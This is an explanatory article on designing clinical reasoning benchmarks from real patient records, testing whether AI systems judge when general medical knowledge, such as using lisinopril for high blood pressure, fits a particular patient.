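# Clinical reasoning benchmarks from real patients: how to test whether AI applies medical knowledge to the patient at hand

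## Background: knowing medicine and applying it to one patient

A clinical reasoning benchmark tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can work through a medical case and reach a sound decision. When the cases come from real patients, the system has to do more than it would on an examination, because it must apply general medical knowledge to one person. For example, lisinopril is a common first treatment for high blood pressure. It is an ACE inhibitor, a drug that relaxes blood vessels by blocking the production of a hormone that tightens them. *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (Parekh, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses lisinopril as its example of a rule with an exception. A patient with narrowed arteries to both kidneys should not take it, and amlodipine, which works differently, becomes the better choice. This patient's kidneys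 depend on the same hormone to maintain the pressure that filters the blood, so lisinopril can cause kidney failure.

A system can state all of this correctly and still recommend lisinopril to the wrong person. Medical knowledge is enough to state the rule, but recognizing when it does not hold takes a judgment of applicability. This is a judgment about whether a piece of medical knowledge holds for this patient, in this setting, at this time. An answer that uses true knowledge but does not fit the patient or the setting is a contextual error. These errors are hard to catch because a reader who checks each sentence against a textbook will find nothing wrong.

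The pattern is common. Doctors prefer doxycycline for Lyme disease in adults but give amoxicillin in pregnancy. A CT scan is the most sensitive test for suspected appendicitis in adults, but doctors start with ultrasound in children to avoid the radiation. Parekh and colleagues connect such cases to an old distinction in logic between ordinary deduction, where new premises never overturn a conclusion, and reasoning where they can, as when a doctor learns one more fact about a patient.

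Doctors argued about how to apply medical knowledge to individual patients long before language models existed. Evidence-based medicine, the movement that since the early 1990s has asked clinicians to base decisions on the best available research, teaches application as a separate step, after finding the research and judging its quality. In a 1996 BMJ editorial that became the movement's standard definition, David Sackett and colleagues warned that even excellent research may not apply to an individual patient. They said clinicians must also decide whether and how a guideline matches the patient's condition, circumstances and preferences. A trial reports an average effect among people who met its entry criteria, but the patient being treated may be older, have weaker kidneys or take six other drugs. Few patients match a trial exactly, so the clinician has to judge whether this patient differs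 in a way that should change the decision.

### The systems and their sources

A language model is a program that has learned to predict how a passage continues from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Whatever medical knowledge it has is stored in millions or billions of numerical settings, so a reader can't look up a fact in it as they could in a textbook. The text it learned from repeats the usual advice about lisinopril many times and the exception less often. The model answers in free text, which makes it flexible but makes its answers laborious to mark.

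A knowledge-grounded system consults guidelines, research papers or a medical database before it answers. The most common design starts with a search step called retrieval, which turns the user's question into a search and ranks passages by how closely they match it in wording or meaning. The system then gives the top few to a language model, which writes the answer from them. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that retrieval alone does not ensure that the passages are relevant, that they support the answer, or that the answer is safe.

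A passage can also resemble a question without applying to the patient. For example, a passage on first treatments for high blood pressure closely resembles a question about high blood pressure, whatever the condition of the patient's kidneys. Some systems instead store medical knowledge as a graph of linked facts, such as "lisinopril treats hypertension" and "amlodipine treats hypertension". Parekh and colleagues observe that such a graph can fail even if it contains the fact that rules out lisinopril, because it doesn't record that lisinopril is the default or that the default changes when the kidney arteries are narrow.

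Guidelines are the most important of these sources. A guideline is a published set of care recommendations, each for a stated group of patients. Professional societies and public bodies usually write them after reviewing the trials. The description of the group matters as much as the recommendation, but a short retrieved passage can easily omit it, because a drug's exclusions may be listed two pages away from the recommendation to use it. Most guidelines also cover only one disease, so a patient with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease falls under at least three, and their advice can conflict.

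Information about the individual patient comes from the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, test results and notes. Staff write in it hurriedly, both to care for the patient and to bill for that care. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which describes a large collection of medical tests, reports that records contain ambiguities, contradictions and specialist shorthand that invented cases probably cannot reproduce. Records are also long. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes 25,174 notes on 3,437 patients who came to one hospital's emergency department between March 2022 and March 2024, or about seven notes per patient. These include discharge summaries, specialists' consultations and imaging reports, and a fact that changes a patient's treatment may appear in only one of them.

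A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Because every system is tested on the same items, researchers can easily repeat the test and compare new models with older ones. But a benchmark measures only the abilities its items require, and for years the easiest items to collect were exam questions.

### Why examination questions fall short

Suppose an examiner writes a question based on the lisinopril case. The examiner describes a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure, mentions a scan that showed narrowing in the arteries to both kidneys, and asks which of four drugs to start. The examiner mentions the scan because it decides the answer, and a well-prepared candidate treats it as a hint. In the man's real record, the same finding might be in a three-year-old report on a scan for abdominal pain, while his list of current diagnoses contains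 only "hypertension". His doctor opens the record to adjust a prescription, and nobody asks about his kidneys. To help, a system has to find the old report, judge whether the finding still holds, and connect it to the drug.

The examiner who writes a question has already done much of the work of applying medical knowledge to a patient, by selecting the facts and stating what must be decided. The examiner also guarantees that one option is right. With a real patient, two treatments may be equally defensible, or the record may lack the one test result on which the choice depends. In the latter case, the right response is to say so and order the test, but examinations rarely reward that response. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of medical benchmarks, found that only 3 of 18 knowledge tests had any question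 for which "insufficient information" was a valid answer.

Models may diagnose less accurately when the relevant facts have not been selected for them. Gong and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models' diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% in conversations with a patient, where the facts come out over several turns. The multiple-choice format also inflates scores, because it rewards guessing and favours models that lean toward certain answer positions or phrasings. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) added more than 15,000 questions to a benchmark drawn from Polish medical examinations and restructured the questions in four ways to remove these shortcuts. They concluded that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence, even though they found little sign of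 contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data.

Examination questions are still useful. A question that states the kidney finding tests whether the system lets the exception override the rule, and a system that fails there is unlikely to do better with a full record. But passing doesn't show whether the system would have noticed the finding unprompted.

### What the existing benchmarks show

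Gong and colleagues searched four databases up to the end of August 2025 and found 39 medical benchmarks for language models. They classified 21 as knowledge-based (testing factual recall and examination performance), 15 as practice-based (testing clinical reasoning, workflow and realistic decisions) and 3 as hybrids. Their main finding was that leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests but 45% to 69% on the practice tests.

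| Benchmark | What the system must do | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Answer licensing-examination questions | 78.6% correct | GPT-4 |
| MedMCQA | Answer Indian postgraduate entrance questions | 72.4% correct | GPT-4 |
| DiagnosisArena | Name the diagnosis in 1,113 journal cases | 45.82% correct | o3-mini |
| MedAgentBench | Complete 300 tasks in a simulated record system | 69.67% completed | Claude 3.5 |
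| HealthBench | Respond well in 5,000 health conversations | 60% on doctors' marking criteria | o3 |

The direction of the difference is plausible, but there is little reason to trust its size. The rows measure different things in different models, and Gong and colleagues express low certainty in comparisons across benchmarks. They still put the gap at 39 to 45 percentage points, which they get by subtracting the bottom of the practice range from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the top of the practice range instead gives a gap of 15 to 21 points. The two examination scores in the table are also below the 84% to 90% that the headline gives for knowledge tests.

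A low practice score does not always mean weak practice. DiagnosisArena uses hard cases from leading journals, and practising physicians averaged 20% on them, less than half the best model's score. The reviewers also could not judge the method of 10 of the 39 benchmarks because the published descriptions were too sparse.

The sorting matters most for applicability, because the "practice-based" category includes benchmarks that are not based on real patients. Among them are HealthBench, whose conversations physicians helped to create, and a set of 3,180 questions from the Swedish licensing examination. MedAgentBench, which draws on Stanford hospital records, and MEDEC, which asks models to find errors in clinical texts from American hospitals, are closer to real patient care. No score in the table separately measures whether a model recognizes that a correct rule does not fit a particular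 patient.

The models in the review are also old. MedQA is now nearly saturated, and *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* puts the best accuracy at about 99%. By contrast, on HealthBench Hard, a subset of HealthBench selected because leading models found it difficult, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 38.59 for GPT-5.6-sol answering directly and 42.26 for Claude-Opus-5 using extended reasoning. These scores aren't comparable with the 60% in the table, because the subset is hard by design, but they show that newer models still have room to improve on practice tests.

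### How often researchers test on real patients

Only 5% of 519 studies of language models in healthcare published between January 2022 and February 2024 tested the models on real patient data. The rest used exam questions, invented cases or questions that experts had written for the purpose. Papers still cite this figure, often without its date. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* repeats it in 2026, and Gong and colleagues give the same percentage but attribute it to a review of 761 studies instead.

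Newer counts are higher but cover narrower fields. Zhao and colleagues looked only at systems that use retrieval and found real patient data in 49 of 157 studies (31%) from January 2024 to May 2026. In eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* counts 45 of 187 studies (24.1%), and another 48 did not make clear where their data came from. *Testing and evaluation of generative large language models* searched only for studies that ran language models on real health records and found 196 between January 2023 and November 2024. The 5% is therefore out of date for current research, but these counts cannot show how fast the overall share has grown, because each covers a different set of studies.

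Real records alone do not settle the matter either. Mehandru and colleagues note that even recent benchmarks with real clinical notes mostly score recall and the final diagnosis. A system can name the right disease from a real record and then recommend the standard treatment to the one patient who should not have it. To detect that, a benchmark has to meet these requirements:

1. It measures whether the system fits knowledge to the patient, and reports this separately from whether the system can recall the knowledge.
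2. Its cases come from real records, cut off at the moment of decision, and include patients whom the usual rule fits as well as patients whom it does not.
3. For each patient and rule, a clinician has recorded whether the rule applies, applies with changes, does not apply, or cannot be judged from the record.
4. More than one clinician has judged each case, and the benchmark preserves their disagreements.
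5. Outside researchers can run their systems on it without exposing the patients.
6. Its scoring can handle free-text answers and agrees with clinicians' own marking.
7. It lets a tester tell a failed search from a missed fact in the record or a misapplied rule.
8. Its scores come with their margin of error and with evidence that the test items have not leaked into training data.

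## Deciding what the benchmark must measure

Before collecting cases, benchmark builders have to decide what a good score should show. "The system reasons well about patients" is too vague to test. A narrower claim would be that, when a family doctor opens the record of an adult with high blood pressure to choose a drug, the system recommends a suitable one and identifies when the usual choice is unsafe. This claim specifies the decision, who makes it and the setting, and each of these limits which cases belong in the test.

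*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability they tested or did not define it. Slightly fewer than half came without any argument or evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test captures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that developers must demonstrate construct validity for the specific claim and use, because accurate predictions alone do not establish it. One of its examples is the use of health spending as a measure of health need. A program can accurately predict how much each patient will cost and still misjudge who is sickest if some groups receive less care for the same illness.

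### The decision, the user and the setting

In the emergency-department benchmark ER-Reason, Mehandru and colleagues define clinical reasoning as starting with several possible diagnoses and revising the probability of each as evidence arrives. So the test reveals one new finding at a time, and the model rates how far that finding lowers or raises the probability of each diagnosis, from -2 to +2. Three further tasks cover routine emergency decisions: how urgent the patient is on arrival, what the final diagnosis is, and where the patient goes next. For these tasks, the right answer is whatever the hospital's staff recorded. A high score on them therefore suggests that a model agrees with the doctors at one academic hospital, but not necessarily that its choices suit the patient.

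The test also depends on who will use the system, because a system's own score doesn't show how well doctors do when they use it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from electronic consultations, in which a generalist writes to a specialist who answers from the record alone. The system takes the specialist's place. In a separate randomized study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better management plans with AI assistance than with conventional resources. They still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, and they often left out good recommendations that the assistant had offered.

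If the users are patients, the cases have to change again. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks and found that less than 0.7% involved self-harm or suicidal crises. These crises were almost absent from the conversational benchmarks, which most resemble the way people use chatbots. A product could score well on all six benchmarks and its developer would still know almost nothing about how it handles a crisis. Rajkomar and colleagues compare the usual practice of not describing a benchmark's mix of questions to publishing a clinical trial without saying which patients it admitted.

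### Using a rule and noticing that one is needed

A doctor may ask a model which blood-pressure drug a patient should take, or may ask only for a summary of the record, in which case the model must first notice that a drug decision is needed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, distinguish the abilities that these two requests require. Evidence application means using a rule correctly when the question is explicit and the necessary facts are supplied. Evidence activation also requires the model to recognize an unstated problem from the patient's data.

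Med Evidence Bench, published in November 2026, has 1,536 items at three levels. A model's score is the share of available marks it earns, and an answer earns no marks if it contains any error on a physician-written list of dangerous errors.

| Level | What the model receives | Items | Scores of ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a published recommendation | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
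| Standardized scenarios | A short written case with the question stated and only the facts it requires | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | A patient's complete laboratory report, some background and no stated problem | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

At the first level, the weakest system missed 8 of 319 questions. Some of the wrong options were advice meant for a different group of patients, but the questions named the group they were about, and the models rarely chose those options. The laboratory reports are about seven times as long as the written cases and include results irrelevant to the problem.

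For the laboratory reports, the physicians who wrote the marking criteria assigned each one to one of six stages of reasoning. The ten systems averaged the following:

| Stage | What the answer must do | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying information | Pick out the relevant abnormal results | 0.770 |
| Calculation | See that an index can be worked out from the results, and work it out | 0.392 |
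| Evidence matching | State the rule that governs the pattern and name its source | 0.165 |
| Evidence application | Judge whether the rule fits the case and draw the conclusion | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | Propose next steps in proportion to the conclusion | 0.160 |
| Critical-error check | Avoid the listed dangerous errors | 0.955 |

One item concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors often estimate this risk with an index called FIB-4, which combines the patient's age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count. A model can flag the raised enzymes without considering FIB-4. The averages suggest that this kind of failure is common, since models usually identified abnormal findings but lost most of the marks for interpreting them.

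The 0.165 for evidence matching is explained by how the answers were marked. To earn the matching marks, an answer had to name a supporting source, most often a Chinese guideline, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could reach the right conclusion for the right reason and still lose the marks for not citing anything. All ten systems scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, which would be odd if they had failed to find the rule. Evidence application, at 0.366, is the stage closest to a judgment of applicability, but it is also the stage where the physicians who checked the marking agreed least.

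The fall in scores from one level to the next is also hard to interpret. The levels use different cases, answer formats and marking criteria, so the drop does not measure the difficulty of noticing an unstated problem. OpenEvidence, a medical system that draws on published literature, improved instead, from 0.363 on the written scenarios to 0.447 on the laboratory reports, although the researchers reached it through its website and ran the other systems differently. The materials and marking were in Chinese, and an answer based on equivalent international guidance may have lost marks. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear whether 0.447 is a poor score.

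The laboratory cases have another limit as a test of applicability. The physicians who prepared them kept the irrelevant results but included only the background that bore on the judgment. A model therefore has to notice something in one report, which is easier than finding an old scan among years of notes. A better design would give the system the same patient twice, once with the question stated and once without, so that any difference between the two scores would come from the missing question.

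### What a complete test item contains

No published benchmark described here records everything such a test needs, so the item below is a proposal. It uses the 62-year-old man from the background section, whose narrowed kidney arteries appear only in a scan report from three years ago.

| Field | Content for this patient |
|---|---|
| Patient snapshot | The record as it stood on the morning of the visit: "hypertension" in the list of diagnoses, recent blood pressures, kidney tests, current drugs and the old scan report |
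| Question, or none | First version: "Which blood-pressure drug should he take?" Second version: "Prepare me for this appointment." |
| Candidate knowledge | The recommendation of an ACE inhibitor as a first treatment, with its source, date and patient group, and the warning about narrowed kidney arteries |
| Applicability label | The recommendation does not apply, because of the scan finding |
| Acceptable actions | Start amlodipine, with or without a referral to a kidney specialist |
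| Dangerous actions | Start lisinopril or another drug that blocks the same hormone; leave a very high blood pressure untreated |

The system sees only the first two fields, unless the tester gives it the relevant passage. The other four form the marking key. Med Evidence Bench comes closest to the third field because it links each medical claim in its criteria to a particular version of a source and records the patient group, threshold and region for which the source holds. Its physicians also checked that the evidence applied to the case before accepting a criterion.

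Wu and colleagues offer the best model for the last two fields. For 100 core cases, they listed 4,249 actions a physician might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular urine test or starting a named antibiotic for five days. Specialists rated how far the benefit of each action outweighed its harm, and how severe the harm could be. They also marked acceptable alternatives, so a system would not lose credit for choosing one reasonable drug over another.

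The results from Wu and colleagues show why the list of dangerous actions must include failures to act. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. This adviser risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but would get full marks on a benchmark that listed only forbidden drugs.

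### When the right answer is to ask, defer or refer

Suppose the man's scan report had said "possible narrowing, dedicated scan advised", and the record contained no later scan. Nobody could tell from the record whether the usual rule applies. A good doctor might ask him whether another hospital did the scan, order one now, or choose amlodipine in the meantime because it is safe either way. A marking key that accepts only "lisinopril" or "not lisinopril" would mark all of these answers wrong and reward a system that guessed.

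*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives a model an incomplete case and has it choose whether to decide, ask for more information, or defer. If it asks, it receives further facts about that patient from a hidden part of the case. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) gives credit to free-text answers that acknowledge that important information is missing, express suitable uncertainty, or ask a clarifying question. Referral should be one of the options because some problems need an examination or a skill that the person asking doesn't have. In TeleMedBench, a test of online consultations, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) mark whether the patient needs care beyond the online visit, in which specialty, and how soon.

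If a benchmark gives credit for caution, a system can earn it by being cautious every time. The benchmark therefore needs cases in which the record does contain the answer, and it should count a request for a fact already in the record as a mistake. Asking well is also difficult. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* cites an earlier benchmark, MediQ, in which models diagnosed less accurately when researchers prompted them to ask follow-up questions.

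A developer might try to solve the problem by instructing the AI not to assume anything it has not been told. Bali, Arakawa and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need*. They recruited 73 patients who were waiting for surgeons to close their wounds after Mohs surgery, which removes skin cancer layer by layer. The patients practised a 14-step dressing routine on a mock wound, following instructions from a voice assistant that could hear but not see them. A researcher secretly operated the assistant.

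The patients made 171 requests, and 160 needed a reply. For 67 of the 160 (41.9%), knowing the procedure was not enough, because the answer depended on what the patient was holding, had already done or could see. A typical request was "Is this the tape?" The assistant couldn't see the object, so the reference answers, written with help from a medical professional, described what the tape looks like and left the patient to check.

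Bali and colleagues then gave the same 171 requests to seven language models, first with only the conversation so far, then with the full 14-step procedure added, and finally with a four-page aftercare handout as well. The average error rate fell from 68% to 63% and then to 55%, but the best model still erred on 39% of requests with everything supplied. But after receiving the procedure, the models began pushing the patient on to a later step before the current one was finished in 35 replies, and stopped doing so in only 7.

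For the second run, the researchers told the models not to infer anything they could not observe, to offer a description or ask for clarification instead, and not to move ahead early. The six models, three of them newer, still erred on 47.5% of requests on average, and the best combination of model and condition erred on 28.1%. The fairest comparison is with the first run's average over the same three conditions, about 62%, although only three models took part in both runs. The instructions probably helped, but errors remained common. Even with the instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a patient who held up a packet that it appeared to be the Vaseline.

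The size of these numbers should be treated with some caution, because GPT-4o marked the replies and people checked only a tenth of them, and only for whether there was an error at all. In the first run, with all the material supplied, unsupported assumptions and premature steps made up only about a third of the errors, and mistakes about the care itself were the largest group. The study used one clinic and a mock wound, and several of the models are now old. But it does separate missing medical knowledge, which a handout can supply, from missing facts about the patient, which a handout can't supply, such as whether he has finished washing his hands.

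### Judging the route as well as the answer

A benchmark that marks only the final decision misses some of these failures. In the PLOS Medicine opinion article *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that this matters most for agents, systems that gather information, order tests and change course as results arrive. In their example, a doctor in an emergency department takes a history from a patient with abdominal pain, uses it to choose blood tests, and uses those results to choose imaging. An agent that orders every test at once may reach the same diagnosis, but it costs more and exposes the patient to more risk.

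One proposal is to judge the steps an agent takes along the way on three criteria. Action appropriateness is whether each step made sense at that point. Process safety covers steps that endanger the patient even if no harm results this time, such as recommending a treatment without checking for reasons to avoid it. Resource stewardship is whether the agent avoided needless tests, referrals and expense. Process safety bears most directly on applicability. A system that recommends amlodipine by habit, without opening the scan report, is right about the kidney patient only by luck and will make the wrong recommendation for another patient.

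TeleMedBench shows that scoring only the clinical plan can miss many failures elsewhere in the consultation. Zhu and colleagues ran models through simulated online consultations and scored the clinical plan, the conversation with the patient and the use of tools separately. A consultation passed overall only if it passed all three. The best system, GPT-6-Astra, passed overall in 23.4% of the public cases. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash had the highest pass rate for clinical plans, at 43.1%, but passed overall in fewer than 1% of cases.

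That second figure also shows the danger of a combined score. Tool use includes whether the final note follows a prescribed format, and models often failed this requirement for reasons that have little to do with the patient. Claude-Opus-5, at its highest setting, ran its tools without an error in 97% of cases but wrote a correctly formatted note in only 17%. A hospital would care about both a misplaced field in a note and a wrong drug, but the wrong drug is more serious, and separate scores show which kind of error a model made.

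Scoring the process at all has drawn objections. If the builders write down one sequence of correct steps, the benchmark penalizes a doctor who takes another sound route. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* that such a test merely replaces answer matching with step matching. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues share this concern and suggest that expert panels define an acceptable range of practice for each case. They also warn that developers may tune agents to the measures without making them more useful. A model's written explanation may also be a plausible account that it made up after reaching its answer.

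Process scoring also takes a lot of work, because it needs a simulated clinic that responds to whatever the agent does and experts who keep the acceptable ranges up to date. Even judging single answers in detail takes many people. Wu and colleagues used 29 physicians, who rated each of the 4,249 actions three times, and Med Evidence Bench needed 14 clinicians to produce 6,411 marking criteria.

Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work for Baichuan, whose medical model is among those tested on Med Evidence Bench, suggest that one reference answer is enough for tasks with a stable truth, such as recalling a fact or assigning a cancer stage, but not for open decisions. In one of their examples, a 63-year-old man has a lung tumour that surgeons could probably remove, and specialists could reasonably prefer either drug treatment followed by surgery or chemotherapy with radiation. An applicability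 benchmark contains both kinds of task. Whether the lisinopril recommendation fits the man with narrowed kidney arteries has one answer, which a tester can mark cheaply. The money for expert judgment should go to deciding what his doctor should do instead, because that question has several answers.

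## Choosing the patient cases

Expert judgment is the most expensive part of an applicability benchmark, and the money is wasted if the cases are poorly chosen. If no patient in the set is an exception to the usual rule, the benchmark cannot detect a system that always follows the rule. Cases come from five main sources, and each leaves out some information that a doctor seeing the patient would have.

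| Source | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital and primary-care records | Clutter, gaps and contradictions; ordinary patients as well as unusual ones | The doctor's reasons, and whatever nobody wrote down |
| Published case reports | The argument for departing from usual care | Ordinary patients, and findings the authors thought irrelevant |
| Online consultations | The patient's own words, with their vagueness and omissions | The physical examination, most test results and often the outcome |
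| Clinicians' real queries | A doubt that a clinician actually had | Problems that the clinician did not notice |
| Invented vignettes | Control over every fact, with no risk to privacy | Anything the writer did not think of |

### What benchmark builders have made from each source

Records come closest to the doctor's task because the decisive fact may lie anywhere in them, though privacy law limits who may use them. The largest recent example, *EHRBench* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2026), turned three collections of American hospital records into 960,067 questions. A medical language model read the coded diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from each hospital stay and picked out a link between two of them, such as high blood sugar and insulin. Software then checked the link against a database of statements extracted from published research. If the link passed, the model supplied wrong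 options, and the pipeline produced questions such as which treatment suits a patient with these diagnoses. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 70.91% on the multiple-choice questions.

EHRBench is a poor test of applicability because its software discards any wrong option that research also links to the patient's condition. This filter is meant to ensure that only one option is right. The 62-year-old man with high blood pressure and narrowed kidney arteries, for example, should receive amlodipine. Lisinopril would be dangerous for him, but the filter would remove it from the options because research supports it for high blood pressure. The model would then choose between amlodipine and, say, an antibiotic.

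Case reports, which doctors publish to describe unusual patients, contain many more exceptions. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, used them to build OGCareBench, a set of 639 questions about patients whom standard guidelines do not cover. They collected 53,617 open-access reports and kept the 28,219 that were recent and rarely cited, because guidelines may already cover a much-cited case. From a random 1,500 of these, GPT-5.2 extracted the course of the illness, the obstacle to standard care, and the step that made the case worth publishing. Each question stops just before that step and asks what to do next. Claude 4 Opus then altered details that should not change the answer, for example by adding an unrelated illness. Eight physicians rated the questions, and the researchers kept only those with one of the top two ratings.

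GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the OGCareBench questions correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved articles. It had also drafted the questions and marked the answers, which may have helped it. The more serious limit for testing applicability is that the builders discarded reports in which doctors merely applied standard treatment to a rare disease. Following the guideline is therefore almost never enough, and a system that always looked for something unusual would have an advantage. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of this kind, has 6,605 questions from 1,407 case reports and adds new ones twice a year, so that some postdate a model's training.

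*MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,250 items sampled from 22 Chinese datasets, 17 of them new. The new material comes partly from conversations between doctors and patients on telehealth sites and partly from anonymised records. Clinicians merged records from different places to reproduce the fragmented and conflicting information of real practice, and 300 physicians took part in the review. However, language models turned the material for the patient-facing tasks into multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, a model received a real clinical report and wrote a question with one unambiguous answer and four plausible wrong ones, which removed the uncertainty that made the report valuable.

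*First, do NOHARM*, the benchmark of electronic consultations, draws its cases from clinicians' queries, which show where doctors feel unsure. These queries leave out dangers that the clinician overlooked. A doctor who never opens a patient's old scan report, for example, will not ask a specialist about his kidneys. A test written for clinicians also may not involve a patient. Lee and colleagues list HealthBenchPro, a set of 525 expert-level free-text items, as not based on cases.

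HealthBench, which uses simulated conversations, is the best-known example of a benchmark with invented cases. Invented cases are most useful for controlled comparison, because a writer can produce the kidney patient's case with and without the narrowed arteries while keeping everything else the same. But the writer also decides which facts matter, so invented pairs work better as a supplement to real cases than as a replacement.

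### The 2024 hospital benchmark and its successors

Paul Hager, Friederike Jungmann and colleagues published an early benchmark from hospital records in 2024. They selected 2,400 patients with abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Every patient had one of four diseases: appendicitis, or inflammation of the gallbladder, the pancreas or small pouches in the bowel wall. A model started with the patient's history and could request an examination, blood tests or imaging reports, and the software returned the results from the patient's record.

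The benchmark mattered because it made models gather information. The models tested were Llama 2 and its descendants, so the scores are now out of date. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine*, written by the benchmark's builders, reports that the best model was 73% accurate when it received all the information at once and 54.9% accurate when it had to request it. Clinicians averaged 89%.

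Its successors have dropped the short list of diseases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds EDBench-CP from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain in the same Boston database. It does not select patients by diagnosis, and the 94 most common main diagnoses cover half of the visits. The system starts with what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, pays an estimated price for each test it orders, and names the diagnosis in its own words. On a sample of 400 visits, the best of ten open-weight models was right about half the time. The models missed between 24% and 45% of conditions that need immediate treatment, such as heart attacks, although the newer models could exceed physicians' accuracy on the same cases.

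A replayed record contains results only for tests the treating doctors performed. If a system orders any other test, EDBench-CP charges for it and reports that no result exists. This avoids inventing results, but a system that sensibly orders a new kidney scan learns nothing from it. EDBench-CP also ends with the diagnosis, so it does not test whether a treatment fits the patient. It shares one hospital with the 2024 benchmark, and that hospital also supplied two of the three collections in EHRBench. A benchmark for family doctors needs records from family practice.

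### Cutting the record at the moment of decision

Suppose the man's doctor prescribed lisinopril, and a hospital letter two weeks later reported kidney failure. A system that can read the letter could advise against the drug without using any clinical judgment. The patient snapshot must therefore contain only what the doctor could have read when making the decision.

The most common source of leaks is the discharge summary. Benchmark builders like it because it describes the patient's case in one place, but its author already knew how the case turned out. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much this hindsight helps a model by giving four language models different versions of the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asking for the most likely of 50 groups of diagnoses.

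| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| The case as reconstructed from information at arrival | 25.4% |
| A summary that a language model wrote, in the usual style of benchmarks | 39.7% |
| The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The usual safeguard is to remove the name of the diagnosis, but this can go wrong. When Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) built *CUPCase* from 3,562 published case reports, they asked a model to delete the final diagnosis, and 5 of the 35 reports they checked still contained it. After a second pass, a fresh check found the diagnosis in none of 35 reports. But Zhu, Li and Mao found that removing names does not solve the problem. When they deleted diagnostic terms from every version, all the scores fell by a few points, but the gaps stayed as wide as before. Ordinary descriptions can also give the answer away. "Melena", the black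 stools that digested blood produces, points to bleeding in the gut, and an author who knows about the bleeding is likely to mention the melena.

The gaps of 14 and 20 points are upper limits on the effect of hindsight. MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time, so the arrival version leaves out parts of the patient's account that a doctor at the bedside would have heard and that the later versions include. Zhu, Li and Mao also tested six systems that could order examinations. These scored 7.2 points higher with the summaries and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories, but their ranking barely changed. Hindsight is therefore less of a problem for choosing the best system than for estimating how often a system will be wrong. The researchers recommend building cases from information documented at arrival, or at least reporting a score on such information alongside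 the main one.

EDBench-CP does not quite meet this standard. It used a language model to rewrite the discharge history as it might have read when the patient arrived, then checked the result for leaks. These rewritten histories resemble the summaries that raised scores in the audit, so the EDBench-CP scores may also be somewhat too high.

Testing AI with complete records can also hide bad decisions. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compares AI systems that saw complete records with systems that received the information step by step. With complete records, 90.9% of working diagnoses already matched the final one, but only 41.9% were defensible given what could have been known at that point. With stepwise information, 87.4% matched and 69.7% were defensible. The systems with complete records would have scored slightly higher on a test that looked only at the final diagnosis.

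A test result can have several times attached to it, so choosing the cut-off takes some care. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) cuts off 154,834 emergency visits at hospital admission. In its data, laboratory results became readable a median of 1.2 hours after the time recorded for the test, and radiology reports 1.8 hours after. *EarlyDx* filters by the earlier time, so its cases may include results that the doctor had not yet seen. An applicability benchmark should filter by the time a result became readable.

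The cut-off should also match a real decision. Only 16% of the visits in EarlyDx have any laboratory results before the cut-off, because the hospital's system usually dated admitted patients' results at or after admission. A better cut-off for the man with high blood pressure would be when the doctor signed the prescription, because someone had to judge then whether the drug suited him.

### Leaving the clutter in

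Each case should keep everything that was in the record before the cut-off, including entries that are irrelevant or contradict each other. In the 2024 benchmark, models often diagnosed better when they received only one kind of information, and their accuracy changed when the same test results arrived in a different order. Tidying a record can therefore raise a score without any improvement in the model.

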